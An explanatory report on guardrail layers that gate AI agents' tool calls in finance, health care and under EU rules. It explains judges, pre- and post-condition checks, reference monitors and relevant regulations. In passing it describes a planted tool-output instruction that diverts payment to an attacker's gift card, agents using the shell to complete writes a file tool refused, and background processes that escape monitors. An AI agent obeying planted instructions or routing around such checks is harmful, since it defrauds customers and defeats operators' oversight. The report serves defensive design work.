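# Runtime guardrail layers for AI agents in regulated domains: checks before, during and after semantic evaluation

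## What a guardrail layer is and where the idea comes from

A guardrail layer is software that sits between an AI model and the systems the model can act on. The model proposes an action, such as a bank transfer or a change to a patient's record, and the layer allows it, blocks it, changes it or passes it to a person. A common design combines fixed rules, written in ordinary code, with a second AI model. Some rules run first, the second model judges whatever they cannot settle, and more rules run just before the action takes effect and again afterwards. The design matters most where actions must follow written rules, as in finance, health care and customer service governed by company policy.

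The model that proposes the actions is an agent, which is a language model that acts on outside systems by calling tools. A tool is a function that another program offers to the model, and a tool call is a structured request to run it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the July 2026 revision of an interface specification that the major model providers have adopted, describes a tool by a unique name and a schema for its arguments. A call consists of the tool's name and the argument values, which in the specification's example are `get_weather` and the location New York. The program that offers the tool runs the function and returns a result, or an error that the model can use to try again.

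A tool call is only text until a program executes it. The commit is the moment when the action changes the outside system, such as when a bank books a transfer or a mail server accepts a message. *Kairos* (2026) describes a system that uses the gap between proposal and commit. The system holds the agent's outgoing effects in a staging area while the agent keeps working, and validates them only just before they commit. If it refuses a held effect, it has to tell the agent, which will otherwise continue as if the effect had taken place.

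A reader can doubt, check or ignore a wrong sentence, but a wrong bank transfer does harm without anyone reading it, and the bank's software may well report it as a success. In a retail example from *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), an agent follows an instruction that someone planted in a tool's output and bills the price difference on an exchange to an attacker's gift card without asking the customer. Nothing in the form of the call reveals the problem. A well-formed call may still be forbidden, because permission can depend on the state of the account, on earlier actions and on what the customer has agreed to. This report uses "policy" to mean the written rules that the agent's actions must satisfy, and calls a tool "policy-permissive" if it runs any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. On a benchmark of simulated customer service, Sankar and colleagues found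 that unguarded agents had executed at least 33 forbidden calls.

Ordinary access control catches much of this, but not all. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) ran 25 scenario trials in a deployed business application with their safety layers selectively disabled. The application's own authorization checks stopped most of the violations. Two changes to the wrong record got through because the user had permission to make them and the requests were structurally valid. Twenty-five trials are too few to show reliably how often this happens, but the mechanism is general.

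### The payments assistant

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses an example small enough to follow through every stage of a guardrail layer. An assistant acts for a user through two tools: `send_email`, which takes an address and a body, and `transfer`, which takes a recipient and an amount. The three rules below follow Ray's, with a specific amount added for the spending limit.

- The privacy rule: never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
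- The daily cap: never transfer more than 10,000 dollars in total to any one recipient in one day.
- The revocation rule: once the user revokes the assistant's access, send nothing more, neither mail nor money.

A short program can enforce the daily cap. For each recipient $k$ and day $w$ it keeps a running total, $\text{spent}_{k,w}$, which starts at zero. When the assistant proposes to transfer an amount $v$, the program allows the transfer exactly when

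$$\text{spent}_{k,w} + v \le 10{,}000.$$

Suppose the assistant can pay each recipient at most 10,000 dollars a day and has paid one supplier 6,500 dollars in the morning. The program would block another 4,000 to that supplier because the total would be 10,500. It would allow 3,500, which brings the total exactly to the limit, or 4,000 to someone else, whose total is separate. The program must take the date from a trusted clock, since an agent that could set the date could reset the total. It must also leave the total unchanged when it blocks a transfer. Under those two conditions, the check is simple arithmetic, and an email about a higher limit has no effect on it.

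The revocation rule is simpler still: the program stores one bit and reads it before each action.

The privacy rule requires checking whether the recipient is on the approved list and whether the message body contains personal data. A lookup can answer only the first question. A pattern matcher will find a card number, but it will also flag a sixteen-digit order number, and it will miss "the tenant in 4B has just started dialysis", which identifies a person and discloses a medical fact without matching any pattern. Detecting personal data therefore requires working out what the text means. This step is called semantic evaluation, and the model that performs it is called the judge.

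A judge's miss rate is the share of violating actions it allows, and its false-block rate is the share of compliant actions it blocks. Ray describes a judge that produces a score, which the layer compares with a threshold. An operator who lowers the threshold to catch more violations will usually block more harmless mail. The daily cap has no such tradeoff because its check requires no interpretation, though a bug or a wrong clock can still make it fail.

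### One email, from proposal to record

Suppose the user asks the assistant to email a new supplier about a late delivery. The assistant proposes a call to `send_email` with the supplier's address and a two-hundred-word body. The call then goes through gates, which are checks that each return a verdict on a proposed action.

The pre-condition check comes first. Ordinary code tests that the call is well formed, reads the revocation bit and looks up the address. Had the user already revoked access, the call would stop here, and the operator would not have paid for a judge. As it happens access stands and the supplier is not on the approved list, so the privacy rule applies and the contents of the message matter. (For an approved recipient there would be nothing for the judge to decide.)

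Next the judge evaluates the body. If it finds no personal data, the call moves on. If it finds some, the layer can block the call or escalate to a person. Ray's gates can also substitute a different action, in this case perhaps the same message with a customer's name removed. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, illustrates escalation with a tool that cancels orders. The software records an interruption instead of running the tool, a person approves or rejects the request, and the same run resumes from its saved state.

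The judge may take two seconds and a human reviewer an afternoon, and the user could revoke access in that time. So a final check, again in ordinary code, rereads the revocation bit and confirms that the message about to be sent is the text the judge evaluated. Sankar and colleagues apply a similar precaution to consent. A customer's confirmation counts only once, and only for the exact proposal and recorded state it was given for.

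The commit comes next, when the mail server accepts the message. A post-condition check then compares the outcome with the intention. The server's log should list one message, to that address, with that body. If it lists two, the layer cannot recall the second, but it can stop the assistant, alert a person and record what happened.

A transfer would skip the judge, since neither the cap nor the revocation rule needs one. But if the bank's server never responds, the money may or may not have moved, and a retry may pay twice. Sankar and colleagues therefore log a reservation before the tool runs, which prevents a single-use operation from repeating while its outcome is unknown. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for authorizing agents' calls, is similarly cautious with quotas. An admitted attempt counts against the quota even when nobody knows whether it succeeded. Under that rule,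 the supplier could never receive more than 10,000 dollars in a day, though it might receive less.

The gates can also fail. If the judge times out, a fail-open layer lets the email through and a fail-closed layer blocks it. For sensitive security work, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed when a review times out or the reviewer is unavailable.

### Many names and no standard

The sequence above is a common pattern, not a standard, and few products implement it exactly. The Model Context Protocol standardizes how a model calls a tool. It requires the servers that offer tools to validate their inputs, and it recommends that a human be able to refuse a call. But Sohail and Haider point out that the protocol does not specify who holds authority over execution or how anyone validates a request before it has side effects.

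Vendors and researchers use overlapping terms for these layers. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) sorts the products by position. Agent gateways sit between the agent and its tools, guardrail engines screen the model's inputs and outputs, policy engines decide on concrete actions, and monitoring tools watch from outside the process. OpenAI's guide distinguishes input, output and tool guardrails. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) divides the field by time into pre-execution guardrails, runtime monitors and post-execution verification. Under that division, the judge and the fixed checks before and after it all count as "pre-execution".

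The word "post" causes the most confusion, because it can mean after the judge, after the action, or after the model has produced its text, even when no action is involved. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) uses "post-condition" in the last sense, for a test of a language model's output. The difference matters because a final check runs before the commit and can still prevent the email, whereas a post-condition check runs after the action and can only detect what the email did.

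### Program proofs, reference monitors and chatbot filters

The vocabulary of pre- and post-conditions comes from the mathematics of programming. In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation that textbooks now usually write as $\{P\}\,C\,\{Q\}$. It means that if the assertion $P$ is true before the command $C$ starts, then $Q$ will be true when $C$ finishes. For a transfer under the daily cap, with $s$ as the recipient's total for the day and $s_0$ as its value beforehand, the triple would be

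$$\{\,s = s_0 \ \text{ and } \ s_0 + v \le 10{,}000\,\}\quad \text{transfer}(k, v)\quad \{\,s = s_0 + v\,\}.$$

Hoare wanted to prove such statements from the text of a program, before anyone ran it. The notation applies only if the program successfully terminates, so it does not cover a transfer that hangs. The reservations and quotas above have to deal with that case.

*Applying “Design by Contract”* (Meyer, 1992) turned the triple into a working method for programmers. Meyer illustrates it with a Paris courier. The client hands over a package of at most five kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. In software, the caller must satisfy the precondition and the routine must ensure the postcondition, so a violation of either one shows whether the bug is in the caller or the routine. Programmers can have these conditions checked at run time, but Meyer treats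 that as secondary. Meyer also argues against redundant checking, because each condition should be the responsibility of either the caller or the routine, never both.

Meyer's division of labour relies on the caller to keep its side of the contract. An agent can't be relied on to do this, because a planted sentence can redirect it, so a guardrail layer tests the precondition itself. Leoveanu-Condrei applies contracts to language models and accepts that a model will satisfy them only with some probability, which repeated runs can estimate. When a contract fails in that system, the software can still return the model's raw output. That is reasonable for a draft paragraph, but it would defeat the purpose of a gate in front of a bank transfer.

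The idea of a checker that nobody can get around comes from military computing. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on computers that users with different security clearances had to share. The threat was a malicious user with legitimate access who could run their own programs. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a table of authorized accesses. The mechanism that does this must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. The panel assessed GCOS III, a commercial system of the time, against these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the operating system suspended that confinement while working on the user's behalf. The operating system, at 200,000 to 300,000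 instructions, was also too big to serve as the trusted checker.

The requirements apply almost unchanged when an agent takes the place of the malicious user. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies them to current agents and concludes that only defences outside the model can be tamper-proof and impossible to bypass. The same audit found three command-line agents that checked file paths in one tool but not in another, so an agent could use the shell to complete a write that the file tool had refused. Toyoda and colleagues count fifteen paths by which an agent's decision can reach the outside world. Five of them, including jobs handed to a scheduler and background processes that outlive the original call, escape every design they studied except enforcement in the operating system's kernel. A monitor in the kernel can observe nearly everything, but the kernel's records do not include the content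 of messages. The monitor could detect that the payments assistant had opened a network connection, but it could not apply the privacy rule.

Even a monitor that nothing can bypass has limits. Sankar and colleagues prove that their checker admits only calls that satisfy the formal policy, provided every consequential call passes through it and its information about the account is accurate. *Agenra* notes that the monitor cannot enforce an intended requirement that was left out of the policy.

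The judge developed more recently, from filters for chatbots. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023) presented a toolkit for writing "programmable rails" around a language model. The rails worked with any model and supplemented safety training, which changes a model's weights so that it tends to behave safely. Such filters mostly checked a model's output. Agents also need checks on arguments, recorded state and effects, and these checks draw on the older ideas.

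The combination is uneasy because a language model with billions of numerical weights cannot meet the third requirement, when Anderson's panel found even 300,000 instructions too many to certify. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) responds by making the judge advisory, so its approval can never override a rejection by fixed code. The payments assistant therefore cannot send an email after the user has revoked access, even if the judge approves it. This rule does not help the tenant in 4B, because none of the fixed checks in the example will catch the dialysis if the judge misses it.

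## What financial and medical rules require of automated actions

The operator of the payments assistant chose the daily cap and could remove it at any time. A regulated firm has less freedom because the law imposes some of its rules. The law also prescribes records, often makes a particular person accountable for compliance, and lets an authority penalise the firm for violations. Very little of this law mentions AI agents. Most of it applies to the firm, so a broker is responsible for an order whether a clerk, a trading program or a language model produced it.

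Designers of a guardrail layer need to know what each duty requires. Software can check an action before it commits and write a record. A duty that calls for a human decision requires a person with time to make it, and a duty to review requires someone to assess later whether the checks have been working.

### The Market Access Rule

The clearest legal duty to check automated actions in advance comes from Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010, before language-model agents existed. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies the rule to brokers and dealers who trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system, including those who let customers trade through their connection.

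The text of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls "reasonably designed" to keep certain orders from reaching the market at all. The broker must reject:

- orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a credit or capital threshold set in advance;
- orders with an inappropriate price or size, and orders that look like duplicates;
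- orders that fail a legal requirement due before entry, or that come from someone who may not trade the security.

The broker must also give access only to people and accounts it has approved, and its surveillance staff must receive a report immediately after each execution.

The capital threshold is the daily cap on a larger scale, with one complication. An order takes time to fill, and a fast program can send many more while it waits. If $L$ is the limit, $F$ the value of the trades already filled, $O$ the value of orders sent but not yet filled, and $v$ the value of the new order, a sound check allows the order only when

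$$F + O + v \le L.$$

Suppose the limit is 1,000,000 dollars, with 950,000 filled and 40,000 outstanding. A new order for 20,000 would bring the total to 1,010,000, so the check blocks it. A check that ignored outstanding orders would count only 970,000 and let the order through. The rule leaves this calculation to the broker.

The rule requires controls to be "reasonably designed", not to stop every bad order, so one bad order that gets through does not by itself prove a violation. The rule sets no acceptable miss rate.

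The rule is stricter about who holds the controls, which must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may hand specific regulatory checks to a customer only if the customer is itself a registered broker or dealer and is better placed to know the person behind the trade. Even then, the broker needs a written contract and a thorough review beforehand, and it remains responsible. It can't hand over the financial checks at all. This rule about ownership is the counterpart of Anderson's tamper-proof requirement. A customer's trading agent may propose any trade, but neither the agent nor the customer may set the broker's capital limit.

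The broker must keep a written description of its controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply. The rule does not require a person to approve individual orders.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker-dealer that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It had been subject to the rule for just over a year when its order router, which used no AI, lost the firm more than 460 million dollars.

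Knight's router split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on the servers. A counter originally stopped Power Peg once a parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg.

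When flagged orders reached the eighth server on the morning of 1 August, the old function ran without its counter and kept sending orders. From 212 small customer orders, it produced 4 million executions in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

Knight's customer interface and order management system both had controls against erroneous orders, but the 212 orders were legitimate. The errors arose later, inside the router, and nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. In the terms of the payments example, Knight had pre-condition checks but no adequate final check. The SEC objected to the absence of a control "immediately prior to the submission of orders to the market". The router did cap order prices, but the cap did not cover orders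 received before the market opened for use in the opening auction, which included all 212.

Knight's post-execution monitoring tool could not stop orders. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million position limit, and senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened. But the tool sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when volume was high. Before the open, from about 8:01 that morning, an internal system had also sent 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

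Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

The SEC brought the case, its first under the rule, in October 2013 and imposed a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of the trading loss. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. Some of the violations concerned paperwork. Knight's compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive had certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was an honest drafting mistake but still counted it as a violation.

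The missing safeguards were cheap. In the SEC's view, a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the whole episode.

### Bank supervisors on agents in 2026

In 2026, bank supervisors issued guidance but no comparable rule for AI agents. Guidance explains a supervisor's thinking to banks or examiners and is not binding in the way a regulation is.

On 17 April, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, revised its guidance on model risk jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The guidance covers the quantitative models that banks use for estimates such as credit scores. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple arithmetic and most deterministic rule-based software. If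 a guardrail layer combines fixed rules with a language-model judge, both parts therefore fall outside the guidance, although a judge that is a small statistical classifier might fall within it. Even where the guidance applies, it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it.

The three agencies said they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents. The law firm Goodwin took this as a sign that formal guidance would follow (*OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon*, 2026). In the meantime, Federal Reserve Vice Chair Michelle Bowman expected banks' other risk-management and governance practices to support their adoption of agents, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

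The most specific US document is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November, which announced a framework for the agency's own examiners. A recent executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the OCC uses the new term for ordinary systems in payments, lending and customer service.

The OCC (2026) suggests that examiners look at what an agent may do, which controls might prevent unauthorised actions, who monitors it, and what evidence there is that the controls still work. Controls could become tighter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that measure, the payments assistant's `transfer` tool would deserve more scrutiny than its language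 model.

The OCC's framework is close to the thinking behind guardrail layers, but it does not require banks to build one. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. Existing obligations still apply. Banks already have to manage operational, compliance and credit risk, and the OCC treats AI as something that can worsen any of these.

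Supervisors tell banks much of what they want in conversation, and outsiders learn about it only through the press. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited unnamed sources in reporting that three US regulators were asking banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. It also reported that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Those plans cover what a bank does after a serious disruption, so they have little to do with whether a single transfer should go through.

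The US Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, also offered frameworks instead of rules. *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment* (Watson, 2026) describes the Treasury's February framework as an adaptation for financial firms of NIST's voluntary general AI framework. NIST began work in April on a version for critical infrastructure and took comments until 6 October on a draft about testing and validating AI systems. A bank could draw good audit questions from the Treasury's or NIST's work, but neither requires it to put a gate in front of an agent.

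### Patient records and clinical advice

For more than two decades, the Privacy Rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) has required hospitals, insurers and many of their contractors to make reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request only the minimum health information necessary for the purpose. Each organisation must determine which staff need which categories of information. It can set a standard protocol for routine disclosures, but for others it must develop criteria and review each request individually. It may not hand over an entire medical record without a specific justification.

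Suppose a billing agent needs to send an insurer the date and code of a procedure. A fixed rule can limit the agent's tool to those two fields before it acts. If the insurer also asks for the doctor's notes, a judge or a human reader needs to review the request, because one paragraph may contain both the reason for the procedure and an unrelated psychiatric history. The "minimum necessary" standard doesn't specify which fields to allow, so the organisation has to decide that before it can write any code.

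The standard does not apply when a provider requests or receives information for treatment, or when the patient has authorised the disclosure. An agent that withheld part of a chart from a treating surgeon would be misapplying the standard and might harm the patient.

HIPAA requires an organisation to name a privacy official, and its Security Rule requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems holding electronic health information. The Department of Health and Human Services can impose civil penalties for violations. The minimum-necessary standard itself does not require a human to approve routine disclosures.

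Clinical advice falls under a different regime. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, but Congress has exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, gives the agency's current reading of that exemption. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not process a medical image or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or sensor.
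2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's history or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

Software that estimates a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can stay outside active device regulation. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device. The fourth condition explains much of the difference, because when a decision is critical and urgent, a clinician is unlikely to have time to examine the reasoning behind it.

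The FDA used to be stricter about software that produces only one recommendation. It now does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the change as a softening that keeps the agency's overall approach. A program may, for example, suggest a specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider. An agent that placed the order itself would probably fail the third condition, because the order would not depend on a clinician's judgment. Purely administrative software, such as billing and scheduling tools, has a separate exemption.

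The law makes the clinician's independent judgment a condition of the exemption. A manufacturer may leave the clinician out, but must then expect to meet the requirements for medical devices, which can include FDA review before sale. Those requirements apply to the product, so they don't amount to a check on each action it takes. The statute is binding, but the guidance that interprets it is not.

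### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The European Union's AI Act sets three requirements for high-risk systems that bear directly on agents. The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, and both its provider and the organisation that deploys it must keep the logs they control for at least six months. People must be able to oversee the system while it runs, including by disregarding or reversing its output and by stopping it. The system must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which includes withstanding errors and faults as far as possible, perhaps with backups or fail-safe plans.

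For most high-risk systems, the oversight duty requires that a competent person be able to interrupt the system, but no one has to approve each action. The deploying organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

As of December 2026, none of these three duties applies yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an EU amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the new date for such systems, including those that assess people's credit, is 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay is meant to give standards bodies time to write detailed technical standards, and a provider that follows the published standards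 will be presumed to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the duties on logging, oversight and robustness.

Once the rules apply, a breach can cost a company up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The high-risk list includes systems that judge whether a person is creditworthy, but it has no entry for payments as such, so an assistant that only sends mail and pays suppliers would normally fall outside it.

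### Legal duties and vendors' versions of them

Only two of these rules, both American, amount to a binding demand for a check before an action takes effect.

| Rule | Check before the act | Record | Human decision | Review afterwards | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Access Rule | Yes, for every order | Written controls and execution reports | Not for single orders | At least yearly, with the chief executive's certification | Binding |
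| HIPAA | Yes, to limit the information | System activity | Not for routine disclosures | Examination of system activity | Binding |
| FDA exemption for decision support | No | No general log | The clinician must remain able to judge | No | Statute binding, guidance not |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not for each act | Automatic logs | People must be able to intervene | Monitoring during use | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
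| OCC examiner framework | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested for some uses | Suggested | Not binding |

Companies that sell compliance software tend to describe more obligations than regulators do. Cutover's *What SR 26-2 Means for Banks Deploying Agentic AI* acknowledges that SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's number for the April guidance on model risk, leaves agents out. It then recommends the structure that the guidance "would have required" had it covered them, beginning with humans in the loop at every material decision point. But the guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it does cover. The OCC's later framework says only that uses with higher consequences may warrant more direct human oversight.

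CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026) warns banks not to read the exclusion as unrestricted permission, and says examiners are already asking every bank how it governs such systems. The warning is fair, and reporting by Anand and colleagues supports a version of the second claim for at least some banks. But an examiner's question isn't a legal standard, so a bank that buys a product to answer it is making a business decision.

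Some vendor advice is good engineering that no particular law requires. Watson quotes Nikhil Goel, an engineer at the data-security company Theom.ai, who argues that an agent should not receive a blanket copy of an employee's permissions. Goel would have each request carry the employee's identity, so that both the access decision and the audit record can be traced to an accountable person. The two wrong-record changes in Sohail and Haider's trials suggest that identity alone would not be enough, because the user's own permissions allowed the agent to make them. A bank may adopt the idea for its audit trail, but neither the April guidance nor the November framework requires this.

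## Turning written policy into checks a program can run

Laws and company policies are written in ordinary prose, which doesn't specify much of what a program needs to enforce them. Before a program can enforce a sentence, someone must decide which tool calls it applies to, which facts matter, where the program can look them up, and what should happen when the condition fails.

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives a small example from an in-car assistant. Whenever the assistant turns on the air conditioning, it must also close any window that is more than 20% open. The executable version has five parts: a tool that reads the window positions, a pattern that picks the right fields out of the tool's reply, a comparison, a threshold, and the action that the rule demands. With $p_i$ as the position of window $i$, it amounts to

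$$\text{air conditioning on} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{close}(i)\ \text{ for every window } i \text{ with } p_i > 20.$$

If the driver's window is at 50 and the passenger's at 20, the program closes only the driver's, since 20 is not more than 20. The sentence settles that case, but it leaves whoever writes the check to decide, perhaps without noticing, whether the windows must close before the air conditioning starts and what to do if a sensor returns no reading.

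In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) tries to make such decisions explicit by rewriting each requirement as a record with seven entries. For the rule "only approved vendors may receive purchase orders", the record names the procurement agent as the actor, creating an order as the action, and the vendor's record as the thing affected. The condition is that the vendor is on the approved list, and the decision is to allow or deny. The last two entries are the evidence to keep (a signed trace of the decision) and the owner (the procurement department). Neither affects the decision, but the evidence is needed to show later that the check ran, and the owner entry to establish who may change the list.

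### Which rules suit run-time enforcement

Some requirements should not become gates at all. Koch considers a requirement a strong candidate for run-time enforcement when four conditions hold:

- The layer can observe the event, and the facts that the rule depends on, before the action runs.
- The rule is determinate enough to apply without open-ended interpretation.
- The organisation can tolerate the intervention, including the delay and the occasional wrong block.
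- Review after the event would come too late.

The approved-vendor rule suits a programmed check because the proposed call contains the vendor's identifier, which a program can look up in the approved list. The lookup takes almost no compute. A wrongly blocked order can usually wait for a person to resolve it, but an order already sent to an unapproved vendor is much harder to undo.

Koch's example of a requirement that can't be turned into a runtime check is that supplier ranking "remain fair, explainable, and contestable". No lookup can determine whether a ranking is fair, and people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about it. Unfairness may also appear only across hundreds of rankings. Koch assigns this requirement to the design of the ranking method, periodic audits, and human review of exceptions. An engineer could still write a gate that checks whether each ranking has an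 explanation attached, but the explanation could be bad, and the firm might wrongly believe that it had enforced fairness.

The payments assistant's privacy rule falls in between. The layer can read the email before it goes out, a short delay does little harm, and a disclosure can't be undone. The rule lacks only determinacy, so it needs a judge.

Koch presents the conditions as heuristics and has not tested them on deployed agents. They also depend on how the agent is built. A vendor list is much easier to enforce if the agent has only procurement tools than if it can also open a shell and write to the database directly.

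### How much of a policy fixed code can enforce

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) assessed whether fixed code could enforce each statement in the policies of three agents. The agents, all taken from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), handle airline bookings, a car's voice commands, and medical records. After setting aside statements that only give information or that no action by the agent could satisfy, the researchers judged that fixed code could enforce 93 of the remaining 126 requirements (74%).

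| Agent | Statements examined | Requirements in scope | Enforceable by fixed code | Enforceable ones that need only argument and state checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 120 | 51 | 42 (82%) | 81% |
| In-car | 18 | 18 | 17 (94%) | 65% |
| Medical records | 88 | 57 | 34 (60%) | 47% |
| All three | 226 | 126 | 93 (74%) | 66% |

The last column counts requirements that ordinary pre-condition checks can cover, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Three other lightweight methods bring the total to 95% of the enforceable requirements: rejecting output that matches no known tool, having software rather than the model ask the customer for a "yes", and sending a fixed message after a cancellation. Only five requirements, all medical, called for rules about the order of tool calls or for tracking where information flows. Even those were fairly simple,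 such as blocking every other tool until the user has authenticated.

Four kinds of requirement resisted:

- Rules about manner, for example that a medical assistant stay neutral and avoid offering medical judgment.
- Rules against making things up. The airline agent may not give information that came from neither the user nor its tools.
- Rules about procedure, such as collecting the customer's details before the details of the trip.
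- Rules that depend on common sense. The airline agent may not offer compensation unless the customer "explicitly asks for it", and a program can't easily determine what counts as asking.

Engineers can sometimes rewrite a rule that is hard to enforce in code so that a program can check it. Hong and colleagues suggest splitting the booking conversation between two agents, one for each stage, which enforces the order of the steps but requires a new architecture. For compensation, they suggest blocking the relevant tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". A program can check that easily, but a customer who writes "I want my money back" would get no compensation. This changes the airline's policy, so the decision should belong to whoever owns the policy, not only to the engineer.

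The 74% figure is probably high for policies in general. The airline and in-car benchmarks were among the few that stated checkable rules; most of the 80 benchmarks the same researchers reviewed did not. The medical benchmark had no such policy, so the researchers asked GPT-5.2 for a set of verifiable rules, which produced 50 requirements, and derived another 38 from an automated hazard analysis. They did not mention enforcement in the request, to avoid biasing the result. Still, no hospital wrote or approved these rules, and some of them were impossible with the tools available. Without the medical policy, the figure is 59 of 69, or 86%, for two fairly narrow jobs.

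A requirement can also count as enforceable before anyone has written the code to check it. Ten of the 34 enforceable medical requirements needed expert knowledge that the researchers lacked, such as the right dosage units for different drugs. Without those ten, the total falls to 83 of 126, or 66%. A hospital's pharmacists could supply the missing tables, so the gap reflects unfinished work more than a limit on what a program can check.

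### Checks written by hand

The most direct way to turn a written rule into a check is for a programmer to read the rule and write the code. One member of Hong's team did this for the three benchmarks. To enforce the rule about cancelling tickets, the programmer added a customer identifier to the cancellation tool's arguments and wrote code to compare it with the ticket's owner.

That comparison doesn't use a model, but the agent still supplies the arguments. The added check will catch an agent that confuses two customers, but unless the identifier is tied to the logged-in user, it will miss an agent that supplies the ticket owner's identifier on behalf of someone else.

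Hand-written checks are usually tested but not proven correct, and programmers leave things out. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that uses a model to translate the same medical policy into Cedar, a language for authorisation rules. The Cedar rules blocked 42 of the 49 test runs in which an agent with a manipulative user had got past the checks in Hong and colleagues' server.

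A programmer who notices that a rule is contradictory or carelessly written may ask what it means, but if they miss the problem, the code enforces the mistake on every call.

### Model-written code with a proof

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a model writes the check, which must then be proven to meet a set of conditions before anyone uses it. The process starts with a plain-language request, for example that the agent may not email addresses outside the company. One model call produces a policy function in Python, which returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. Another produces a contract, which lists the logical conditions the function must satisfy.

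Three rounds of correction follow. First, a model looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them. If no user is available, a model picks the most plausible answers. Next, the system generates tests and rewrites the function until it passes them or the system reaches a limit on attempts. Finally, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove a Hoare triple in which the policy function is the command and the contract supplies the precondition and postcondition. If the proof fails, the model receives the verifier's error report and tries again.

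A successful proof covers every input that meets the precondition, which no finite set of tests can do. But it only shows that the code satisfies the contract, and a model wrote both. If the model takes "company address" to mean any address that contains the company's name, the function and the contract would both allow mail to `acme@attacker.example`, and the proof would succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the soundness of the verification depends on the user checking that the contract matches what they meant. A compliance officer who can't read formal logic would find that hard to check.

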